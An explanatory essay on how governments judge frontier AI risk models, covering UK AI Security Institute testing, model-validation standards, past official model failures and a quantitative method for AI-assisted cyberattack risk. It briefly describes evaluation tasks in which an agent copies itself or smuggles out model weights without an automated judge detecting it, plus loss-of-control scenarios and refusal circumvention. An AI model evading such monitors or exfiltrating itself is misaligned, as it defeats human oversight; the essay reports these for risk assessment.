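# How governments judge their risk models for frontier AI, and what makes AI risk evaluation reliable

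## What an AI risk model is and why governments need one

A risk model for artificial intelligence (AI) is an explicit account of how an AI system could lead to harm. It traces the steps from what the system can do, or tends to do, to people losing money, health or life, with an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. Governments use risk models to decide how to treat frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. They also use evaluations, which are structured tests of those systems, because the tests provide much of the evidence for risk models.

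On 20 February 2026 a UK member of parliament asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology what assessment it had made of "the adequacy of current risk modelling for frontier AI systems". Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the department, replied on 5 March by describing the role of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the department that tests leading AI models before and after release. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the institute exists to deepen understanding of frontier AI risks. It works with the national security community and with companies, and part of its job is to make risk evaluation "more scientifically rigorous and reliable".

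The answer contains no assessment of whether the risk models are adequate. An unpublished one may exist, since the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers only part of the institute's methods and aims because the rest is too sensitive to publish. Anyone outside government who wants to know whether the models are good enough has to start with two questions that the exchange left open: what an assessment of adequacy would contain, and what would make the evidence behind a risk model reliable. Narayan acknowledged, by writing "more", that the evidence could be better, but did not say how far it falls short.

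### The basic terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that over 100 experts helped to produce, uses "frontier AI" to mean particularly capable general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, from writing code to answering questions about chemistry. A system that counts as frontier today will stop counting once others overtake it.

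The word "model" has two meanings here. An AI model is a computer program, usually one that has learned from data how to turn an input into an output. An AI system is one or more such models together with the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window or a filter on the answers. A risk model is reasoning that people write down. Many researchers also use the term "threat model" for the part of that reasoning that covers who or what could cause the harm, and how.

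A hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm. A criminal group with access to an AI model that writes good code is a hazard, whether or not the group ever attacks anyone. A capability is a task that a system can perform, including how well and under what conditions. A propensity is something the system tends to do without anyone directing it to.

A model's propensity (what it tends to do) can change even when its capability (what it can do) stays nearly the same. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models further to sound warm or empathetic. The warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, which suggests that their capabilities had hardly changed.

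A safeguard is a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or checking who may open an account. A test on the public version of a model measures capability and safeguards together, so a low score could mean that the model lacks the skill or that its refusals are working. The difference matters because users sometimes find ways around refusals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, is the US government's testing body for frontier AI. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 notice *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A test on such a version comes closer to measuring the capability itself.

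Harm is damage, such as stolen savings or a hospital being unable to open its patient records. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a dangerous capability alone doesn't determine how large the risk is. An AI model that can write excellent ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) poses very little risk on a disconnected computer in a laboratory, while a mediocre one used by ten thousand fraudsters may pose a good deal.

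### From a capability to a harm

One example is a criminal group that wants to use an AI model to help it break into a company and hold its data to ransom. In a companion answer on the same day in March, Narayan named cyber misuse as one of the risks AISI concentrates on, and the stages of a cyberattack are better mapped than those of most other AI harms. The chain below is simplified.

| Step | What a laboratory test can inform | What depends on attackers, defenders and victims |
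|---|---|---|
| The group obtains an AI model that assists it | How often the model refuses, and how easily a rewording defeats the refusal | Whether the group tries at all, and which other models it could use |
| It picks a company and finds a weakness | How well the model finds flaws in software | What software the company runs, and whether its staff have fixed known flaws |
| It builds a tool and gets in | Whether the code works against test machines | The skill of the people directing the model |
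| It stays inside and reaches valuable data | How far the model gets in a simulated network | Whether anyone is watching the real one, and how fast they react |
| It steals or locks the data and demands money | Very little | Backups, insurance, the decision whether to pay |
| Customers, patients or staff suffer | Nothing | Who relied on the company, and for what |

Even in the upper rows, a test measures only part of the risk. For example, AISI has measured how far models comply with criminal requests, which bears on the first step. With government partners, it wrote queries seeking technical help with crime, some openly harmful and some that also had innocent uses, and enlarged the set by repeating and rewording them. It tested various models, and another AI model graded each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. AISI acknowledges that the test was text-only, asked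 each query without follow-up, and measured only compliance. It could show that a model tends to comply with a request for advice on embezzlement, but not whether the advice would help someone embezzle more than a search engine would.

For the technical steps, Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, report a contest in which an AI system working by itself found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, which is strong evidence about one link. They also report that results from tests where the AI model can read a program's source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code an attacker cannot see, and that most cyber evaluations tested isolated skills rather than a full attack. AISI's agenda accordingly includes tests on whole sequences of tasks in simulated company networks, which bring laboratory testing closer to the fourth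 row of the table but do not reach the fifth.

In the right-hand column, test scores may not track harm at all. The skill that lets an attacker find a flaw also lets the company find and fix it first. If defenders adopt new AI models faster than criminals do, successful break-ins could fall even as the models' scores for finding flaws rise steeply. Underground markets also already sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, so break-ins could rise in a year when the best models barely improve, because more people are trying.

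Some harms would come from malfunction rather than from an attacker. In the most serious version, which researchers call loss of control, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The risk model then has to consider the system's propensities instead of an attacker's motives, so testing capability alone leaves out much of what an evaluator would want to know. Other harms, such as job losses, build up from ordinary use by millions of people.

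### Where the evidence comes from

Different kinds of evidence bear on different links in a risk model. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that testers put to each AI model and score. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. This suggests that the model has the relevant knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

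An AI agent is a system that can carry out a series of steps on a computer with little human help. In agent tasks, testers give an agent a job to finish in a mock environment. AISI has built 50 such tasks to test whether a system could copy itself across the internet. In one of them, the agent has to smuggle out a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, while doing a legitimate job and without an automated judge detecting it.

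In red-teaming, people or sometimes automated systems act as the adversary and adapt their approach to the system they are testing. AISI uses mixed teams of cyber and AI specialists for this because its quick automated tests often don't reveal everything a model can do. However, if a red team finds nothing, that does not show that the risk is low.

Human trials, or uplift studies, compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI system, usually with ordinary internet access as the baseline. They come closest to measuring what a risk model has to estimate about attackers, but they are hard to run for the most dangerous tasks. Researchers who ran a realistic trial on weapons development, for example, could violate national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention.

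Experts judge the links that nobody can test. They may make a forecast or take part in a structured exercise such as the Delphi method, in which a panel works towards agreement through several questionnaires.

Incident records describe what has gone wrong in actual use, and only they can cover the whole chain of steps that leads to harm. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. But incident records become available only after the harm, and it is hard to infer causes from them. For example, recorded attacks may rise because attackers are using AI or because defenders have become better at noticing attacks.

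### Why a government needs more than test results

Officials cannot decide what to do from a test result alone. In 2025 several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Whether that uncertainty about a capability warrants a filter, a delay or nothing at all depends on how many people would try to make such weapons, what else would stop them, and how many others they could hurt. Some experts think that obtaining equipment and regulated materials, and then carrying out the procedures, rem

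ains a serious obstacle for novices. Two officials can therefore accept the same test result and make opposite decisions. If neither has written down a risk model, they may not be able to find where they disagree.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may adopt measures that fail or do damage, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. A risk model does not resolve this dilemma, but it can show which missing fact would most change the decision and is therefore worth paying or waiting for.

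Emergency planners also need risk models. The UK government publishes a National Risk Register, a list of serious risks, to help people prepare for them. On 20 February 2026, the Cabinet Office was asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk, roughly a long-running pressure rather than a sudden event, and that the government keeps all entries under review so that the scenarios suit preparedness work. Planners cannot prepare for AI in general because they need to know what happens first, what follows, and which service has to respond. A risk model consists mostly of this information.

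The people who gather evidence about AI risk rarely make the decisions based on it. AISI and CAISI test models, while the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Developers also do much of the testing, and the science committee of the House of Commons has asked ministers how confident they are that this work is robust enough. Within the UK government, testing and decision-making are split between departments. In January 2026 Narayan described AISI's role as building an evidence base so that the government can understand the security implications of advanced AI. In another answer that day, Narayan explained that the department that houses AISI does not set danger thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence do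 that work. Officials in those four departments did not run AISI's tests, so they need an explanation of what a score implies about harm before they can use it.

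## What it means for a risk model to be adequate

A risk model is adequate if it is good enough for the decision it will inform, so nobody can judge its adequacy without knowing the decision. Consider a model of ransomware attacks by criminals who use AI. If a minister is choosing between paying for faster software repairs and paying for better backups, the model only has to rank the two correctly. But it has to give some idea of how bad the attacks could get if the minister is deciding whether a developer may release an AI system without extra safeguards.

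*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, suggests that setting or enforcing a danger threshold may need cautious assumptions and an upper estimate of the risk, while a rough or low estimate may be enough for choosing between safeguards. Even a large difference between two models' estimates of yearly damage would matter little for that choice if both models ranked the same safeguard as best.

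UK government analysts already work with a definition of this kind. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for analysts across departments, defines quality analysis as "fit for the purpose it was commissioned to meet". The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (2014), a government research body, also built its advice on checking models around fitness for purpose and did not try to accredit methods in general.

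### Truth, precision and following the procedure

A risk model can be adequate without being true in every detail. For example, a ransomware model that falsely treats all hospitals as alike may give a decent national estimate, but it would be a poor guide to which hospital needs help first. Conversely, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can still do damage if a bank applies it to a new product or keeps using it after customers have changed their behaviour.

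Precision is also a poor sign of adequacy. In an invented example, a safeguard costs £10 million a year and would halve the losses from some type of attack. On money alone, it is worth buying if losses would otherwise exceed £20 million a year. One model puts those losses between £30 million and £120 million, and another puts them between £19 million and £23 million. Assuming both ranges fairly reflect the uncertainty, only the first model is enough to justify a decision, because the second range, though much narrower, includes £20 million. Some experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop also doubted that extra detail is worth having when data are thin, because it can give a false sense of accuracy.

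Following the rules doesn't show that a team's risk model is adequate, because the team could keep every record its department requires and still leave out the route that would lead to most of the harm. The Government Analysis Function accepts that no single piece of guidance can settle whether an analysis is good enough for its purpose. For AI, there also isn't an agreed procedure yet. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what that is.

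### The standards governments apply to their own models

In 2012 the competition to run trains on the UK's West Coast Main Line collapsed. Errors in models had contributed to the government giving bidders incorrect information, according to the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022). The heads of the civil service asked Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's most senior official, to examine how departments check their models.

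Macpherson's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (HM Treasury, 2013) recommends putting a single named official in charge of each important model throughout its life. That official confirms that the model's users understand its limits and main assumptions and are using its results appropriately. If the official cannot confirm this, the department should not use the model until the problem is fixed. The official also has to check again when the department wants to use the model for a new purpose or when circumstances have changed. In frontier AI, circumstances may change whenever a developer releases a stronger system, so a confirmation might be valid for only a few months.

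*The AQuA Book* grew out of that review. The Government Analysis Function published the first edition in 2015 and a revised one in June 2025. It requires someone other than the analyst to check every analysis, even a quick and simple one. Analysts should also keep a log of each assumption, how reliable it is, how much it affects the result, who made it and why, and who approved it. The amount of checking should rise with the consequences of an error, the novelty of the method and how much the decision relies on the analysis. If a government relied on a new kind of risk model to decide how to treat frontier AI, the model would probably need a great deal of checking.

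US regulators wrote their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, for banks, which use models to estimate how much they could lose. It centres on "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These people need a reason to criticise, the competence to do it, and enough influence that others act on what they find.

In April 2026 US regulators replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the advice to begin with a clear statement of purpose, but it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. SR 11-7, issued in 2011, called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the new guidance lets the timing of checks vary with the model and its use.

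### Verification, validation and uncertainty analysis

Verification means checking that the team built the model it meant to build. A ransomware model might multiply the number of attacks attempted in a year by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the average loss. If somebody enters the monthly number of attempts instead, the answer will be a twelfth of what it should be, even if the theory is good. A second analyst who builds the same model separately from the same specification would probably catch the mistake. One firm told Macpherson's team that a typing error rarely changes the whole meaning of a prose document but can have profound consequences in a model.

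Validation checks whether the model matches the world well enough for its intended use. A model can pass verification and fail validation, for example by correctly calculating the success rate of a type of attack that criminals no longer use. The cover letter to the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) divides validation into three parts. Reviewers examine the reasoning and evidence behind the model's design. They monitor whether changes in the market or in the bank's customers have made the model out of date. They also compare its results with what actually happened, if possible by back-testing, which means making the comparison over a period whose data the modellers did not use to build the model.

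Uncertainty analysis estimates how much a risk model's answer could vary, given what the modellers don't know. When the model is a chain of steps, the range can be large even if nobody is wildly unsure about any single step. Suppose that an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and that each has a 50% chance once the previous one has succeeded. The whole attack then succeeds about 3% of the time. If each of those chances could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, the attack's chance of success could be anywhere from 0.2% to 17%, roughly a seventyfold difference.

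Modellers can find out which inputs matter most by varying them and watching the result, a method called sensitivity analysis. If changing an input hardly changes the result, an error in that input may not matter much. But a model can give very stable results and still be wrong, because every version of it may leave out the same thing. Modellers therefore need to try different model structures as well as different numbers in the same structure.

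The Government Analysis Function wants the person who commissions an analysis to agree on acceptable margins of error with the analyst before the modelling starts and, if possible, to explain what different degrees of uncertainty would mean for the decision. For the £10 million safeguard above, the analyst would then know from the start that all that matters is whether the losses are above or below £20 million.

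### Official models that reviewers found wanting

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. Its analysts broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events, gave each event a probability, and combined the probabilities. According to Jackson and colleagues, whose work it inspired, the study was the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system this way. The commission later asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study, and the group reported in 1978.

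Lewis's group thought the basic method was sound and that the commission should use it more widely. But the group found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, and could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core meltdown was too high or too low. It also found the calculations hard to follow and the executive summary a poor description of the study. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, but it continued to use the method.

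A committee of the US National Research Council was harsher in 2008 about the Department of Homeland Security's model of bioterrorism. The department had assigned fixed probabilities to terrorists' choices, as an engineer would to the failure of a pump. But terrorists can watch what defenders do and change their plans. If a government stockpiles a vaccine against one disease, an attacker may choose another, so the model could overstate how much the vaccine improves safety. The committee also thought the model was too complicated, and advised against using it for decisions until the department had corrected the model's faults.

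The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its planners had concentrated on influenza and relied too much on a single "reasonable worst case". They had also put more thought into coping with the effects of a pandemic than into preventing its spread. The inquiry recommended that governments in the UK assess a wider range of scenarios. A very accurate estimate of the risk from influenza would not have fixed these problems.

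During the pandemic, NHS Test and Trace, which ran coronavirus testing in England, used epidemiological modelling for the much narrower purpose of planning its staff and testing capacity. The National Audit Office found that the service underestimated demand in September 2020, which contributed to slower results and limits on the tests available to the public. Underestimating demand during a new epidemic doesn't by itself prove that the model was bad. If the forecast was very uncertain, planners could have held spare capacity because of that uncertainty, so whether the modellers made it clear matters as much as their central estimate.

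After a mistake, a department can at least learn why its checks failed. When the Department for Education made an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25, it held an internal review into why its quality checks had missed the error. It also commissioned and published an independent review.

### A checklist

Seven tests follow from these standards and cases. The right-hand column applies each to a model of AI-assisted ransomware.

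| Test | What a reviewer should ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Which decision is the model for, and how large an error would change it? | Choosing between repairs and backups, or deciding whether to require a safeguard |
| Coverage of pathways | Which routes to harm are missing, and could one of them outweigh the rest? | An attack on one software supplier that reaches thousands of companies |
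| Traceable assumptions | Can an outsider find each assumption, the evidence for it and the person who chose it? | The share of criminal groups that would use AI |
| Honest uncertainty | Does the range allow for mistakes in the structure as well as in the inputs? | Attackers moving to weaker targets when defences improve |
| Independent challenge | Did competent people with no stake in the answer try to find faults, and did the modellers have to respond? | Reviewers from outside the AI developer and the team that built the model |
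| Usefulness to the decision | Can the person deciding see which action the estimate supports, and what would reverse it? | The level of losses at which a safeguard becomes worth its cost |
| Revision | Which events would force the team to revise the model, and who is watching for them? | A new AI system, or an attack by a route that the model left out |

The number of these tests a model passes is a poor measure of its adequacy. The Reactor Safety Study did well on several, but Lewis's group found its uncertainty so badly understated that the commission abandoned the study's overall figure. The tests can also conflict, since a team that adds pathways to improve coverage may end up with a model that no outsider can follow. Jackson and colleagues note that there are no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, so a reviewer has to judge when to stop. The model's stated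 purpose helps with that judgement, because a missing pathway matters only if including it could change the decision.

### Right about the average year

A risk model that predicts ordinary years well but leaves out a rare catastrophe is hard to assess with any checklist. Suppose some type of cyberattack costs a country £100 million in a normal year, and each year there is also a 1 in 200 chance of an attack that costs £100 billion. The catastrophe adds an average of £500 million a year, so a model that leaves it out misses five sixths of the expected loss.

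Back-testing probably wouldn't reveal this. The chance that no such catastrophe happens in twenty years is about 90%, so in nine countries out of ten, reviewers would find that the model had done very well over that period. They would learn almost nothing from that record about the part of the risk that matters most. The Federal Reserve gave a related warning in its 2011 letter that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times, because the data may not reflect worse conditions.

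The model may still be adequate for setting the yearly budget of a police unit that deals with ordinary attacks, but not for deciding whether to release an AI system that could make the catastrophe more likely. Testing for coverage of pathways and independent challenge would expose the problem, because someone would have to consider what the records could not contain. Revising the model after new events is a poor safeguard here, because the event that would prove it wrong is the catastrophe.

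The modellers could add a guess for the catastrophe, but it might be very loose. If the yearly chance could be anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, the catastrophe's average yearly cost lies between £20 million and £2 billion, which is between a fifth and twenty times the cost of ordinary attacks. Publishing a single figure from the middle of that range would be misleading. An honest team would give the estimate for ordinary years separately and say that the decision depends on a probability that nobody knows well. If the team cannot make even a loose estimate for the catastrophe, it should label its total as a lower bound. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios.

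### The objection that frontier AI has no track record

Critics can fairly object that these standards came from fields with steadier systems and more data. A bank has records of millions of loans, and next year's borrowers will mostly resemble this year's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that even existing standards for managing AI risk mostly address narrow systems, which do one kind of task. It also finds that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so quickly.

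A deeper difficulty, according to Jackson and colleagues, is that the AI catastrophes governments worry about most have not happened, so nobody can check a model of them against outcomes the way insurers check a flood model against records of floods. Waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose of the model.

The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but this gives the objection less support than it seems to. The exclusion concerns AI systems that banks use as tools, not written risk models about AI. Reviewers can read a risk model's assumptions and argue with them even if nobody fully understands the AI system.

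Nuclear and bioterrorism modellers also had few disasters to learn from, but reviewers still found serious faults in their work. Lewis's group found that the nuclear study had understated its uncertainty, and the National Research Council's committee pointed out that terrorists adapt. A lack of outcomes makes it very hard to confirm a model, but reviewers can still find its faults. Of the seven tests, only revision depends directly on new events, and those events can be much smaller than a catastrophe.

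I think this reply is right about whether reviewers can judge AI risk models, but it does not show that the models would pass.

Reactor analysts had failure records for pumps and valves, and a reactor's design stays much the same for years. Frontier AI modellers have less data on each step, and a new system can change several steps at once. Bioterrorism is the closer comparison because the attackers adapt. Reviewers of the bioterrorism risk model advised against using it until the department had corrected it.

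Modellers can check parts of a model when they cannot check the whole. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a model's estimates with the results of uplift studies on novice hackers. They also recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and how confident the modellers are in it, so that a team can tell which assumptions a new AI system or a new kind of attack has overturned. It is unclear whether enough partial checks could justify trust in the final number, because the steps that nobody can test may matter most.

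In its 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve told banks that lacked the data to validate a model to pay even more attention to the model's limits, inform senior managers of them, and compensate, for example by restricting the model's use or also relying on other methods. Under the same approach, a government could use a risk model for frontier AI to choose between safeguards well before it could use that model to declare a system safe. How much evidence it would need to declare a system safe depends partly on who has to prove what.

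## How a risk model is built and turned into numbers

Most developers of frontier AI choose safeguards without estimating how much harm a system would cause. Their published safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur write malicious software, and list the safeguards required once a test shows that a system has reached a threshold. These rules are quick to apply, but they only check for a source of risk and don't measure how large the risk is.

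Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that these frameworks often leave out who would attack, whom, and how. A rule about a single capability can also miss two capabilities that are dangerous only in combination. Because nobody has measured the risk, nobody can say how much a safeguard reduces it.

Murray's team, mostly from SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, proposes estimating the harm itself. The result would be a claim such as "if an AI model scores above this level on this benchmark, we are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year". A government could compare that estimate with a limit it had already set. US aviation regulators set a similar limit. Failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

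A developer that has estimated the risk can still use a threshold. If its risk model shows that harm becomes unacceptable around a certain test score, that score is a sensible trigger for a safeguard. Without a risk model, it is hard to justify choosing that score over another.

### An invented example

Suppose criminals make 40 attempts a year to extort money from some type of company. They have a 0.5 chance of getting in. Once inside, they have a 0.4 chance of reaching valuable data, and once there, a 0.3 chance of locking it. Each successful attack does £5 million of damage. The expected loss is the product of all these numbers:

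40 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × £5 million = £12 million a year

Now suppose that AI raises the chances for the last two steps to 0.6 and 0.45:

40 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.45 × £5 million = £27 million a year

The £15 million difference is the risk that AI adds. Each of the two steps became 1.5 times as likely to succeed, so the loss became 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as large. A tester who looked at only one step would have missed much of the change.

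The expected loss averages over many possible years, but an official may care more about the bad ones. If the attempts are independent and every success costs exactly £5 million, the chance of losing at least £25 million in a year rises from about 9% without AI to about 64% with it. If a rule limited the chance of such a year to 10%, AI would raise the risk from just under the limit to far above it, even though the average loss only a little more than doubles.

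### The six steps of the method

Murray and colleagues propose a method that starts with choosing scenarios. For cyberattacks, they define a scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack. They take their lists of each from existing sources where they can, so that other teams can repeat the exercise. Their lists allow 560 combinations. They remove the implausible ones (amateurs rarely attack well-guarded defence sites), favour types of attack that have been common, and look for scenarios that cover the main ways AI could help attackers.

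In the second step, the modellers break each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. The 40 attempts above might be 10 groups making 4 attempts each. Separating these two numbers is useful because AI could bring in new attackers or make the existing ones work faster. The modellers usually split the chance of success further by working backwards from the harm to the events it requires.

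It is hard to know how finely to split an attack into steps. Smaller steps are easier to match with a test, and they show which step holds attackers back. But a detailed model includes only the routes its builders thought of, while an expert asked only whether a state's hackers would get into a network can allow for others. Experts who estimate individual steps may also each imagine a different attack, so that their combined answers describe no attack that could really happen.

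The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, using past rates, case studies and expert review. To check that the cybersecurity expert reviewing their estimates was paying attention, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and a planted error is probably easier to notice than a mistake the whole field shares.

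Next, the modellers choose measurements, which they call key risk indicators, to show how much AI would help. Red-teaming and uplift studies give fuller evidence, but they are expensive, and each covers only one AI model, which is soon replaced. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks. They look for ones that researchers respect, that contain tasks like those in the scenario, and on which the best AI models still score well below the maximum.

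The fifth step links the benchmark to the risk. The modellers rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and ask experts a question about each of roughly five of them. For example, if this were the hardest task an AI model could solve more than nine times out of ten, how likely would a criminal group with full access to the model be to develop the malware it needs? The answers form a curve that relates benchmark performance to probability. When a developer releases a new AI model, the modellers can use its benchmark results to read a probability off the curve without asking the experts again.

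Finally, the modellers multiply the probabilities of steps that must all succeed, as in the example above. If either of two routes is enough, they work out the chance that both fail and subtract it from 1. With a 0.3 chance of getting in through a deceptive email and a separate 0.2 chance of getting in through a software flaw, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44.

A Monte Carlo simulation carries the experts' uncertainty through to the result. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the range an expert considers plausible, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. Each calculation uses only one expert's answers, so that it reflects a view somebody actually holds. The spread of the calculated losses shows how uncertain the total is.

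### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The team applied the method to nine scenarios in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The attackers ranged from amateurs to the most capable states. The last column of the table shows the change in estimated yearly damage from a world without useful AI to one where attackers have unrestricted use of the best AI models of October 2025.

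| Attacker | Scenarios | Change in estimated damage |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur with up to $1,000 | Deceptive emails that lead to a redirected invoice | Rose, by the largest proportion of the nine |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data with bought passwords; tricking staff into giving up passwords to sell | Rose in both |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Flooding a company's systems with traffic; ransomware at a small company; ransomware at a large company | Rose for flooding and for small companies, fell for large companies |
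| Leading cyber-capable institutions | Sabotage of a small electricity utility; sabotage of a large one | Rose in both |
| The most capable states | Espionage | Fell |

A rise in seven of nine scenarios is weak evidence of what share of cybercrime AI makes worse, because the team included only scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers appreciable help.

Murray and colleagues took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 aims, such as gaining access or moving between machines. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change the quantities in the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, and nine accepted. The experts followed a variant of the Delphi method, in which they gave estimates separately, discussed them in an online workshop run by experienced forecasters, and then revised them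 separately.

For each quantity, experts gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. With ten quantities and five levels of AI capability, each expert made 50 of these estimates per round. The process can take up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model.

The team considered about two dozen benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests and records how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The best results the team used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, so the team's "state of the art" figures describe AI models that newer ones have since overtaken. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI model can deceive people, so the largest estimated rise, for deceptive emails, depends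 on a guess about how well an AI model that solves hacking puzzles could do at a quite different kind of task.

#### Simulated experts

The other eight scenarios needed far more estimates than nine volunteers could provide, so the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They compared its answers with the human experts' answers on the one scenario both had estimated.

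The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. But their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. The gaps grew when the modellers multiplied these quantities together, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. A few very large possible losses also pulled the humans' average above the range containing the middle half of the results simulated from their estimates.

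The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but one language model played all five, so their estimates were hardly independent. They also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI model. This was inconsistent, because the team had told them that the more capable model could do everything the weaker one could. One human expert reviewed all their estimates for implausible values.

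The two falls in the table are probably partly due to how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. They reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average by itself. For quantities such as damage, the team calculates the average by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value, and the highest value, then dividing by six. In a hypothetical case, the baseline damage ranges from £1 million to £21 million and is most likely £2 million, so the average is £5 million. If an estimator then says that with AI the damage is most likely £3 million and lies between £2 million and £4 million, the average falls to £3 million, even though the most likely damage has gone up.

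#### What the estimates can support

When Murray and colleagues assumed AI models that could solve essentially all the benchmark tasks, their damage estimates were significantly higher than for the models of October 2025, and the range of estimates widened in almost every scenario. The increase came mainly from a higher chance of success in some scenarios and from more attackers or greater damage in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The team found no clear sign that AI would lead ransomware groups to switch to larger companies.

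The team's estimates leave out improvements that defenders might make in response, and the team assumes that attackers can get around any safeguards. It counts only economic damage and thinks it may have underestimated rare, very large losses. It advises against basing decisions on the exact figures but thinks they can help set priorities.

There is some reason to trust the comparisons more than the totals. In the invented example, if the true damage per attack were £10 million instead of £5 million, both yearly losses would double, but the loss with AI would still be 2.25 times the loss without it. Errors in the simulated experts' estimates of AI's effect, however, would change that ratio.

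### How errors multiply

Suppose a modeller estimates three factors (the number of attempts, the overall chance of success and the damage per success), and the true value of each could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to double it. If all three estimates are too high by a factor of 2, or all three are too low by a factor of 2, their product will be wrong by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

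If the errors are independent, some of them will usually cancel out. Suppose they are also log-normal, so that an estimate is as likely to be too high by some multiple as too low by the same multiple. On a logarithmic scale, the errors add, and the combined error grows with the square root of the number of factors. With three factors, each known to within a factor of 2, the product is known with the same confidence to within a factor of 2 raised to the power √3, or about 3.3. The £27 million estimate becomes a range of about £8 million to £90 million. If the errors all went the same way, the range would be £3 million to £216 million.

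With ten factors instead of three, the combined error is a factor of about 9 if the errors are independent and over 1,000 if they all go in the same direction. The errors often won't be independent, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, and an expert who underestimates one ability will tend to underestimate the other. Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that if tests fail to bring out everything an AI model can do, every risk model that uses those tests will produce estimates that are too low.

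Modellers could estimate how each pair of factors is related, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues note that five factors form 10 pairs and ten factors form 45. Most current models treat the factors as independent. Estimating the relationships can make a model worse, because the extra estimates have their own errors.

### Bayesian networks

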